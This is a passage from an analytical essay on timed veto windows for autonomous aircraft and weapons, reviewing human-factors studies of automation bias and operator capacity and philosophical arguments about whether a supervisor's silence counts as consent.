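The researchers have also given two accounts of where their awareness results came from. The 2005 report uses observers' ratings, because the ratings disagreed with the operators' answers to questions sent by chat. The later article by Cummings and Mitchell attributes the same results to the chat answers. The observers' ratings partly depended on how many targets the operator had missed, so they are not independent of the overall score.

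The operators who had veto boxes often didn't use them. They correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, but only 5 of those times with the box. The other 8 times, they deleted the target from the aircraft's route, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and weren't just clicking on boxes, which seems right. It also suggests that people may prefer to correct the plan as soon as they learn of a problem, so a good interface should let them do that instead of making them wait for a countdown.

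These results are hard to compare with those of Ruff and colleagues. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as the closest match to management by consent, and report that it performed worst. But in that version the software suggested changes to the schedule, and the operator still armed and fired by hand. No version had the software prepare each attack for the operator to approve. The poor result for the active version is therefore stronger evidence against that planning aid than against management by consent.

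### People also approve things they haven't checked

A person who has to approve each action may still approve a mistake. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, tested this with 30 airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 757. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents with instructions from air traffic control, and every descent contained a conflict. In some cases the instruction had incompatible goals, and in others the flight computer was about to carry it out inappropriately.

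The pilots often missed the conflict and let the computer proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the conflict lay in how the computer would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the computer was going to do more than they expected. Poor feedback and difficulty in predicting the computer's behaviour both contributed.

These were professional pilots using a familiar type of aircraft, so inexperience can't explain the result. The finding also applies to vetoes, because a pilot who cannot see what is wrong with a proposal will not object to it. A veto window may give a pilot enough time to press a button but far too little to work out that a route change will also make the aircraft descend early.

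The manual operators in the MIT study also attacked targets they should have left alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators had developed a regular way of scanning the screens, which kept the workload manageable but made their actions automatic. They also often had little time between the order to spare a target and its scheduled attack. Requiring a button press ensures that a person acts, but that person may be pressing it out of habit.

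### Automation bias

People can also miss mistakes because they rely on a machine's proposal instead of looking for evidence themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid responded to 97%. The aid also sometimes recommended a wrong action, and students often followed the recommendation even though reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

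Missing an unannounced event matters most for an abort button, because nothing prompts the pilot to use it. Following a wrong recommendation matters for the veto itself, because the pilot learns the computer's decision from the notice before looking at the situation.

In the MIT study, Cummings and Mitchell saw signs of automation bias among the operators who supervised automatic firing. They think these operators were content to leave arming and firing to the computer and did not check each attack against the updated orders. The operators readily changed routes, perhaps because they saw routing, but not firing, as their job. This explanation is reasonable, but there were too few errors to demonstrate it.

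Intervening also has practical and social drawbacks. A pilot who objects early may be acting only on a suspicion and may delay a useful action for nothing, but waiting for better evidence leaves less time and may mean dealing with a worse situation. A pilot who is repeatedly blamed for unnecessary vetoes has a reason to stay silent, even if the interface makes objecting easy.

### Why attention fades

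Monitoring gets harder when almost nothing goes wrong. In an experiment Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. They had no other task, whereas a pilot supervising several aircraft has many other things to look at.

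Consistently reliable automation can make people worse at noticing its failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people several tasks in a flight simulation, one of which a computer monitored for them. Participants noticed about 33% of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing between high and low. People who had only the monitoring task did well in either case, so participants missed failures mainly because they were busy with other tasks.

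In the earlier calculation, the pilot's veto rate could decide whether a strike meets its 95% threshold. Suppose 90% of proposals are right, and the pilot vetoes 5% of those. If the pilot vetoes 33% of wrong proposals, a proposal that isn't vetoed has only about a 93% probability of being right, and the strike fails the threshold. If the pilot vetoes 82% of them, the probability is about 98%, and the strike passes. These rates don't transfer directly, because noticing that a computer has missed an engine fault isn't the same as judging an attack.

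A pilot's veto rate may be much higher during testing, when faults are common, than after months of uneventful flights. Designers cannot sensibly restore the pilot's attention by making the software unreliable.

### Losing track of several aircraft

In the MIT experiment, Mitchell and colleagues recorded how long aircraft waited for an operator's attention and sorted the delays by cause, which helps show where the operator's time goes.

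| Cause of the delay | Average per half-hour mission | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| The operator had not noticed that the aircraft needed help | 264 seconds | −0.89 |
| The operator was already working on that aircraft | 82 seconds | −0.26 |
| The operator was busy with another aircraft | 35 seconds | −0.59 |

Operators' failure to notice that they were needed caused more than seven times as much total delay as queueing did. The earlier queueing example left out this delay, the largest in the experiment, because it assumed that a pilot starts on the next request as soon as the previous one is finished. A pilot can fail to object even when no other request is waiting.

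The correlation between unnoticed delays and low scores is very strong partly because the researchers counted each missed target in both measures, adding 30 seconds of waiting time and deducting points from the operator's score. The breakdown of the delays doesn't depend on that correlation, but the researchers had to infer from clicks and screen recordings what an operator had failed to notice.

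Although the automation took over the firing, operators with exception management took about as long to answer chat messages as those with manual control, and longer than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues think operators in the exception-management group were working hard to keep track of aircraft whose actions they no longer started themselves.

In the busier mission, some operators became overloaded. One lost track of the right route for an aircraft, tried several wrong ones and then gave up on its targets. That aircraft circled for over seven minutes, but two of the operator's other aircraft kept closely to their plans. A second operator tried to look after all four aircraft and did much worse, leaving one circling for nearly five minutes and missing six targets in all.

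Cummings and Mitchell conclude that temporarily concentrating on fewer aircraft worked better, although they illustrate this with only these two cases. With a veto window, the same strategy has a dangerous side effect, because the neglected aircraft keeps carrying out its proposals. The software would need to detect when the operator stops attending to that aircraft and switch it to a default that does not depend on a veto, such as holding if that is safe.

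### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used the MIT data to improve a simple model of operator capacity. The original model estimates the largest number of similar, independent vehicles as

capacity = NT / IT + 1

where NT is the neglect time, for which a vehicle can perform acceptably without help, and IT is the interaction time, which the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable state. If an aircraft can manage alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can help six others in the meantime, for a capacity of seven.

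This assumes that the operator notices each problem immediately and is never busy with another one. The revised model adds the waiting time (WT) caused by queues and by problems that the operator hasn't noticed:

capacity = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each aircraft in the example also waits 22 seconds for the operator, the capacity falls from 7 to about 4.5.

That is a drop of 36%, the same as Cummings and Mitchell found for exception management in the busier MIT mission. The figure compares the model's results with and without waiting times, so it does not mean that switching from consent to exception management reduces capacity by 36%. Exception management had the smallest drop of the four versions, and the largest was 67%.

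The result still matters because automatic firing did not remove the human limit. Even if the software handles every routine action, somebody has to notice when one is inappropriate. Better automation can let an aircraft go longer without help, but it may also make the operator slower to notice when the aircraft needs it.

The revised model gives an upper limit rather than a staffing recommendation. It uses delays measured in people supervising four aircraft, which would probably be longer if the same people supervised eight. It also counts all delays equally, although a minute's delay might make one aircraft burn extra fuel and lead another to attack the wrong target. A limit based on average performance could therefore be far too high for dangerous actions.

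Some researchers instead use the share of time that an operator is busy, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly above 70%. In the earlier queueing example, each aircraft took up about 2% of the pilot's time, so this limit would allow 35 aircraft. The MIT operators had other tasks besides deciding whether to veto, but some of them lost track with only four aircraft. A pilot who looks idle may still not know that an aircraft is about to make a mistake.

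How well people use a veto also depends on their experience and the task. Porat and colleagues found that experienced military operators could monitor the condition of up to 15 aircraft, but could control the missions and cameras of only three. A veto on a battery warning is closer to monitoring, while a veto on an attack requires much of the knowledge an operator gains from controlling the mission and cameras.

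### Better notices and explanations

The same study includes a simple demonstration of how a better display can help. Five operators with 4 to 7 years of experience monitored the condition of five simulated aircraft. At first, they could see the readings for only one aircraft at a time and had to compare them with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and operators noticed most faults late.

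Porat and colleagues then showed all the aircraft at once and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The check took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults early, after about five seconds on average. They did just as well with ten aircraft. The same five people tested each design, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the improvement was large and the tests were at least a month apart.

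The new display did not help them find the cause of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average with the old one. A bright warning can get a pilot's attention within seconds, but the pilot may still need several minutes to decide whether the proposed response is right. If the aircraft cannot wait that long, the veto window will close before the pilot has made an informed decision, even with a better alarm.

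Operators may also leave extra information unused. In the study by Ruff and colleagues, participants could open a three-dimensional view of the scene at any time, but they used it only when they weren't busy. This is another reason to put the facts needed for a veto in the notice itself.

In the wrong attacks in the MIT study, the news that a target had been removed appeared in a chat window. The veto box was in another part of the screen and showed only the target, the action and the time, so the operator had to remember the message and connect the two. It would have been better to show recent changes to the target's status inside the box, and better still if the software had blocked the attack until somebody resolved the contradiction.

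Explaining the software's reasoning has had mixed effects. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people chose between plans a computer suggested for a group of unmanned vehicles. When the computer also showed its reasoning and uncertainty, people were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and they didn't take longer to respond.

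Other explanations make people agree with the computer more often, whether or not it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, where people used a computer's advice to judge the tone of reviews and answer logic questions. A veto notice should therefore include reasons to doubt the proposal, such as the age of the sensor data or a disagreement between two sensors, as well as reasons to accept it.

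### Fewer requests and better practice

Software can also overload people by suggesting improvements too often. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment in which software produced new plans for several unmanned vehicles at three different rates. Fast replanning could raise the operator's workload so much that the system performed worse, even though each new plan was meant to improve it. An aircraft should therefore not open a veto window for a very small gain, such as a route change that saves ten seconds.

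Limiting each pilot to one open veto window at a time would reduce the competition for attention, but only if the other aircraft can safely wait. If two urgent hazards arise together, the second aircraft needs either another pilot or a default action that would be justified without a veto.

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) argues that systems should help operators attend to the right tasks at the right times. The active version in the MIT study was meant to do this by highlighting busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggesting that operators delay targets to spread out the work. But operators spent so much effort trying to perfect the future schedule that they neglected what the aircraft were doing at the time. They also kept requesting delays at the last moment, when there was almost no chance of approval.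 For a veto window, it would be safer to highlight the most urgent decision that the pilot can still change.

A second pilot often helps too. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally outperformed one person handling the same number of vehicles, but one person did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend time coordinating. For vetoes, this is a reason to give each pilot separate aircraft, since two pilots watching the same ones may each assume that the other will object.

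Training can make people check a computer's advice more thoroughly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had received only a warning about possible errors. The training reduced insufficient checking but did not eliminate it.

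One session before deployment may not be enough, because months of correct proposals can teach pilots to assume the next one is correct too. Airport security software occasionally inserts an image of a fictitious weapon into a screener's X-ray display. A pilot station could similarly show an occasional false proposal, which the aircraft would not carry out, and reveal the test immediately afterwards. It should do this only when the pilot has time to spare, so that the test doesn't distract from a real decision.

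Such tests would also measure the veto rate on which the value of silence depends, but a fairly large number of them are needed. If a pilot catches 8 out of 10 test proposals, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which includes rates below the 57% required for the earlier strike. If the pilot catches 24 out of 30, the interval runs from about 61% to 92%, which is entirely above 57%.

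### From the simulator to an operational crew

Experiments like the MIT study are much better at showing how a design can fail than at predicting how often a trained crew will make a particular mistake. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not experts and that more training could change the results considerably, particularly by reducing the delays that operators failed to notice. But experience doesn't remove the underlying problem, which also appeared among the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's study.

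The missions also differed from ordinary work because the simulated aircraft moved about four times as fast as real ones, which compressed an attack lasting several hours into half an hour. This probably made overload more common than on a quiet patrol. Operators may also have been more alert, because something happened every few minutes and they knew that researchers were watching. Catching one bad proposal a month on overnight shifts takes a different ability, and operators may do it less reliably than a veto rate measured in a busy half-hour suggests.

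Much of this evidence also comes from studies of old automation. The firing software in the MIT study followed fixed rules, and could attack a removed target because it did not take into account the message the operator had received. Newer software could compare such a message with the planned attack and catch some contradictions without help. The remaining mistakes may be rarer and harder for a person to recognise, especially if the software explains them convincingly.

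More accurate software can be safer overall even if it makes the pilot less attentive. If 10% of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the pilot vetoes 80% of the wrong ones, 20 get through. If only 2% are wrong but the pilot vetoes just a third of them, about 13 get through. In the second case, though, the pilot's silence raises the probability that a proposal is right only from 98% to about 98.7%, so the default action has to be justified almost entirely by evidence that the software is accurate.

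## Whether silence can count as consent

If software is right 98% of the time, silence from an inattentive pilot adds hardly any evidence that a proposal is right. That silence could still count as permission. Someone who agrees to lend a friend a car gives the friend a right to drive it, even if lending it was a bad idea. An operator who defends an automatic action by pointing out that the pilot could have objected is claiming that silence gave this kind of permission.

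### What consent is

The American philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions for silent consent while examining the old claim that people consent to a government by living under it. He published them in a 1976 article and then, in almost the same words, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Simmons defines consent there as knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily giving someone else a special right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act. Several other things look like consent but don't meet all of this definition.

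| | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The pilot would like the detour but hasn't seen the notice | An act that authorises it |
| Acquiescence | The pilot has given up vetoing needless detours because the aircraft keeps proposing them | An intention to authorise them |
| Failure to object | The pilot is on the telephone | Knowledge of the proposal |
| General oversight | The pilot is on duty and able to intervene | A decision about this particular action |
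| Legal responsibility | A commander answers for an attack that better planning would have prevented | Agreement to that attack |

People can also take on obligations without consenting to them. Simmons gives the example of a baseball player, who may have to accept the umpire's decisions simply because he joined the game. Similarly, a pilot who accepts a shift may have to answer for what happens during it, but accepting the shift doesn't authorise each thing the aircraft does. A pilot's silence also doesn't relieve anyone else of responsibility. McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that the law of war places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a commander who planned one keeps those duties however the pilot reacts.

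The definition needs some adjustment for aircraft. Simmons holds that people consent to the actions of other people. Software isn't a person, so a pilot who consents is authorising the aircraft's operators to let it proceed. The pilot also can't give away other people's rights. A pilot may be entitled to choose the route, but people on the ground still have a claim not to be hit.

### Simmons's conditions and the veto window

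Simmons imagines a company chairman who moves the next board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday at eight and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, he argues, the members have consented, assuming they were all awake and heard the question. He lists five conditions for silence to count as consent, and each has a counterpart in the design of a veto window.

| Condition | What a veto window needs | A design that fails |
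|---|---|---|
| The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this | A notice that the pilot sees, explaining that silence will let the action go ahead | Another window covers the notice |
| The person has a definite and reasonable period to object, and knows how | Enough time to judge the proposal, and a veto control that the pilot knows | The pilot moves the sticks, which doesn't cancel the action |
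| The end of the period is clear | A countdown that matches the aircraft's clock | The aircraft acts while the screen still shows five seconds |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | One button and a working link | The pilot has to enter a whole new route |
| Objecting isn't extremely harmful to the person | No severe punishment for an honest but needless veto | Pilots lose their jobs over needless vetoes |

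On Simmons's account, a pilot's silence can count as consent only if the pilot knows both what the aircraft proposes and that consent is at issue. A pilot who reads the whole notice but takes it for a routine status message doesn't meet this condition. If the pilot misunderstands the situation, the procedure or the deadline, Simmons says, silence may indicate only a breakdown in communication.

The condition about harm is more lenient than it looks. A board member's silence still counts as consent if they were nervous about speaking to the chairman or afraid of losing a lift to the station, but not if objecting would have meant resigning and giving up company benefits. So a pilot's silence probably still counts as consent when the supervisor grumbles about needless vetoes.

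The one exception Simmons allows to these conditions is when the person confirms that the silence was meant as consent. A pilot who confirms this before a veto window's countdown ends has simply approved the action.

### Which silences are consent

If the window is long enough and the veto works, a pilot who reads and understands the notice and lets the countdown run out has consented, even if they dislike or misjudge the proposal. But a pilot who is still comparing the route with the map when time runs out hasn't consented, because the window was too short for that decision. The aircraft can't distinguish these cases because it receives no response in either.

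The pilot's consent also covers only what the notice made clear. If the notice mentions only a turn and the aircraft also descends, the pilot has consented only to the turn. This matters because the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment were most likely to miss a problem when the computer was about to do more than they expected.

On Simmons's account, a sleeping pilot hasn't consented, because the person must be awake and aware of what is happening. Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, challenges the awareness requirement by imagining a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement. The others could naturally tell this person later that not objecting amounted to consenting. Edward suggests that silence can count as consent if the person is responsible for not paying attention. He adds that board members could agree, on joining, that their silence will count whatever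 they intend.

Both suggestions might apply to a pilot who accepted such a rule and then carelessly dozed off. They are much less convincing for a pilot who has been on duty for 14 hours because the relief crew never arrived. Edward also leaves open that unintentional consent can create minor obligations but not very serious ones, so the pilot's silence might count as consent to a detour but not to an attack. For the attack, it is simpler to say that the careless pilot is to blame for sleeping and that nobody on shift consented.

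*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) offers a legal version of the same idea, interpreting tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. An aircraft could be programmed on the presumption that a pilot on duty is awake, and the operator could drop that presumption on learning otherwise. This works tolerably well for a detour, because a pilot who wakes up can turn the aircraft around, but it is useless after a missile has hit, because the pilot cannot reverse the strike.

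A pilot facing twelve 20-second countdowns at once has time to judge only one or two of them. At about 12 seconds per decision, the average in the earlier queueing example, judging all twelve would take nearly two and a half minutes. The pilot's silence may be consent to the one or two actions judged in time, but it isn't consent to the rest, even though each notice would have met every condition if it had arrived alone. A pilot who glances at the list and decides to trust the software has at most consented to relying on the software. A single button that pauses everything would make objecting easy again, but only if the aircraft can safely wait.

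If the link has failed, the pilot's silence isn't consent, and the pilot may even have sent a veto that never arrived. This is true even if the pilot had read the notice and decided to let the action go ahead, because the pilot was entitled to change their mind until the countdown ended. An instruction given before take-off, such as to avoid storms whenever the link is down, may still permit the action, but that is prior authorisation and doesn't depend on the pilot's silence.

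A silent pilot has clearly consented only if they understood the proposal and chose not to veto it. The aircraft can't tell whether they did without asking, and a pilot who answers yes has given explicit approval.

### Sharkey's argument against timed vetoes

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), thinks a timed veto is unacceptable for weapons even when the pilot is awake. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) condenses the research on supervisory control into five levels. Level 1 gives the human the most control, as on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

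| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting an attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto | Unacceptable |
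| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

His argument against level 4 has roughly these steps:

1. Judging a target requires deliberation about what it is, whether attacking it is necessary and who else might be harmed.
2. Deliberation needs time and attention, and pressure easily disrupts it.
3. People with only a short time to veto fall back on fast, automatic reasoning, which accepts suggestions and overlooks doubts and missing evidence.
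4. The attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, so the weapon will attack targets that nobody has properly checked.
5. The law of war presumes that civilians should be protected, so an unchecked target should be spared.

Sharkey illustrates the third step with a man firing a rifle. An operator in a hurry may take him for an enemy fighter, while one who looks around the scene might see that the man is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

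The steps about psychology depend on the length of the window, since an operator with ten minutes and nothing else to do can deliberate. The same steps also apply to required approval, which is why Sharkey rejects that too. He cites an experiment by Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who had to approve the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. In the MIT experiment described earlier, the operators who fired by hand destroyed the most targets they should have spared. There is therefore little experimental support for ranking a veto below approval.

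The last two steps, which concern the default action, support the ranking better. When approval is required, an inattentive operator may approve a bad attack by reflex, but one who is asleep or unreachable can't. With a veto, the attack goes ahead in all these cases. A longer window doesn't remove the problem, because an operator can sleep through ten minutes as well as ten seconds.

Sharkey's example from combat is less helpful. In 2003 (he says 2004), during the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. He attributes this to the demands of a fast veto, but in accidents like these the effect of the default action can't be separated from the effects of time pressure and a computer that had misidentified friendly aircraft.

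The argument also assumes that a program selected the target. If a pilot has identified a launcher and ordered the attack, a veto window just before impact gives the pilot one more chance to stop it. What happens if the pilot doesn't respond still matters if a bus has arrived since the order, but a person has at least made the judgment that Sharkey wants.

Other writers would make the rule depend on the action. Marra and McNeil, in *Understanding “the Loop”*, suggest that the law could let a drone fly through empty space by itself but require human approval before it shoots, even if it could shoot without help. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels, but would set the required level according to the weapon's mission, where the weapon operates and how it performs its tasks. This seems more workable than one rule for all weapons, since shooting down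 a missile over open sea and attacking a car in a town raise very different doubts.

### Consent when somebody switches the system on

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply to Sharkey, with good reason, that the important consent comes earlier. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), a former official of the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, places human judgment in a commander's decision to authorise force and an operator's decision to launch or activate the weapon.

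One of Horowitz's examples is the Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats to handle manually. Another is a future missile that finds its own target after launch and cannot be recalled. In both cases, he argues, accountable people have decided to use force, so no later approval is necessary.

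A signed order meets Simmons's general requirements for consent much better than silence does, because the commander who signs it is awake, knows that it authorises something and usually has time to refuse. If the order already covers the default action, the pilot's silence during a countdown doesn't have to count as consent, and the veto is only a way to withdraw permission that somebody has already given.

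The reply works only if the commander knows what the order permits. *Losing control of our humanity*, another account of Sharkey's levels, published by the peace institute ICIP, warns that being "in the loop" could mean no more than programming a weapon for a mission. An order to "defend the area" might meet that description even if the commander doesn't know what the weapon will treat as a threat. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging systems by time, geography and discernment. A commander would similarly need to know how long the weapon will operate, where it can go and how well it can tell targets apart.

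The software must also keep to these limits in conditions like those it will operate in. Horowitz accepts that this is easier in some places than in others. He expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight because it could encounter so many kinds of target, whereas software can more easily learn to recognise enemy ships or aircraft.

A commander who consents to a whole mission also consents to its errors. If a system will make 40 proposals and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, there is about a 55% chance that at least one is wrong. The commander can't say which one, and so consents to a rate of error rather than to any particular mistake. That may be reasonable for detours, but for attacks the commander would have to justify accepting a better-than-even chance of at least one wrongful attack.

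Commanders may agree to activate a system because they believe that a pilot will be able to stop it. If that pilot is asleep, the commander's consent rests on a false belief and can't substitute for the pilot's. One useful test is whether the commander would have signed the order knowing that nobody would watch the countdowns. If not, the order should allow the default action only if a pilot is able to respond.

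It is also unclear how early is too early. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) lists as open questions how far a person can be from an act, in distance and in time, and still control it. The answer probably depends on how quickly the situation can change, as with the expiry time of a prior authorisation.

### Whether meaningful human control requires a veto

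Campaigners argue that weapons should have to be under "meaningful human control", and two accounts of this standard are especially relevant to vetoes. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions and derives two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

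Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack, the system has to detect children and not attack. Good results alone don't show that it meets this requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained it. A pilot could watch the software classify a hundred photographs correctly, raise no objection, and never discover that it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

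Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. That person doesn't have to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver who can no longer steer properly is still responsible for an accident because they decided to drink before driving.

Neither condition for meaningful human control requires a veto. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under such control without always responding to its operator's reasons, if it sufficiently responds to those of designers, legislators or others. Auto GCAS is probably under meaningful human control when it rescues an unconscious F-16 pilot, because the pilot and the designers both want to avoid a crash and its engineers understand what it does.

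But a veto is sometimes the only practical way to achieve tracking. If a pilot hears on the radio that a ceasefire has begun, the aircraft can respond to the ceasefire only if the pilot can tell it to stop. The veto matters most when new reasons to stop are likely to arise after activation and the software can't detect them.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, base their account on how armed forces already use weapons. In their view, control has three components:

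- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and its operators have trained, so that people can control its use effectively.

They contrast this with a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. That person acts every time but has very little control, and much the same is true of someone who approves by reflex.

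In 2014, ICRAC proposed a general requirement to be able to abort an attack, and Sharkey's guidelines repeat it. Horowitz and Scharre reject the requirement because a thrown rock cannot be called back either, so it would rule out weapons that people have accepted since the sling. This is a good objection to requiring a veto for every weapon, but it is much weaker for an aircraft that circles for hours, because the aircraft, unlike a rock, can pick a new target long after launch.

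Article 36, the British organisation that introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, wanted a human operator to start each attack with a positive action. When an operator lets a veto countdown run out in silence, the attack meets this requirement if it started when the commander activated the system, but not if it started when the countdown ended. Designers and regulators would have to agree on which moment counts as the start, or they could read the requirement as either allowing or forbidding timed vetoes.

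The European Society of International Law's *Filling the Empty Box* is the account that comes closest to requiring a veto. It gives human control three roles, one of which is to act as a fail-safe that prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on protected people. A veto window can do this if the pilot recognises the malfunction in time. Otherwise, something else must do it, such as an automatic limit on where the weapon may fire.

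### What consent is worth

Some people would say that this discussion misses the point, because consent matters only as a way to prevent errors. On this view, if the aircraft chooses better detours than the pilot, asking the pilot only makes the flight worse.

This is mostly right for detours. But some choices have no correct answer until somebody decides what matters. In the Navy's man-overboard searches, somebody with the authority to risk the aircraft had to set the policy of giving up a drone to keep track of a person. Once somebody has set the policy, software can carry it out very accurately, and asking the pilot each time does little except catch mistakes.

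Consent also affects who can fairly be blamed. Marra and McNeil distinguish rules meant to make machines accurate from rules meant to keep somebody accountable. The latter could require a person to approve each attack, or could let the machine decide as long as somebody answers for its errors. A veto that the pilot can't really use serves neither purpose, because it prevents no errors and leaves the blame with someone who had no real choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked the necessary knowledge or capacity can be unfair, and that courts may find such blame difficult to enforce. A company that relies on a pilot's silence in these conditions would do better to admit that the aircraft acted on the company's authority.

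The opposite objection is that no improvement in safety can replace a human decision to kill. Suppose software would attack the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, while people using the same information would do so five times. Someone who still required a person to decide would have to accept four more wrongful attacks in every 1,000. That isn't necessarily irrational, since many people would want a human judge to decide a criminal case even if software made fewer mistakes. But the comparison is imperfect because a defendant can speak to the judge, while a person seen through a drone's camera can't explain anything to the pilot. The victims of the four extra attacks would also have a strong complaint against requiring a human decision.

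Even a pilot's explicit consent doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, notes that consent binds only if its content is acceptable, and that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to commit a crime.

People who think only a person may decide to kill should insist on explicit approval, because with a veto window the attack would go ahead even if the pilot were asleep. Those who think better accuracy could be enough should ask for evidence that the weapon is more accurate when nobody is watching.
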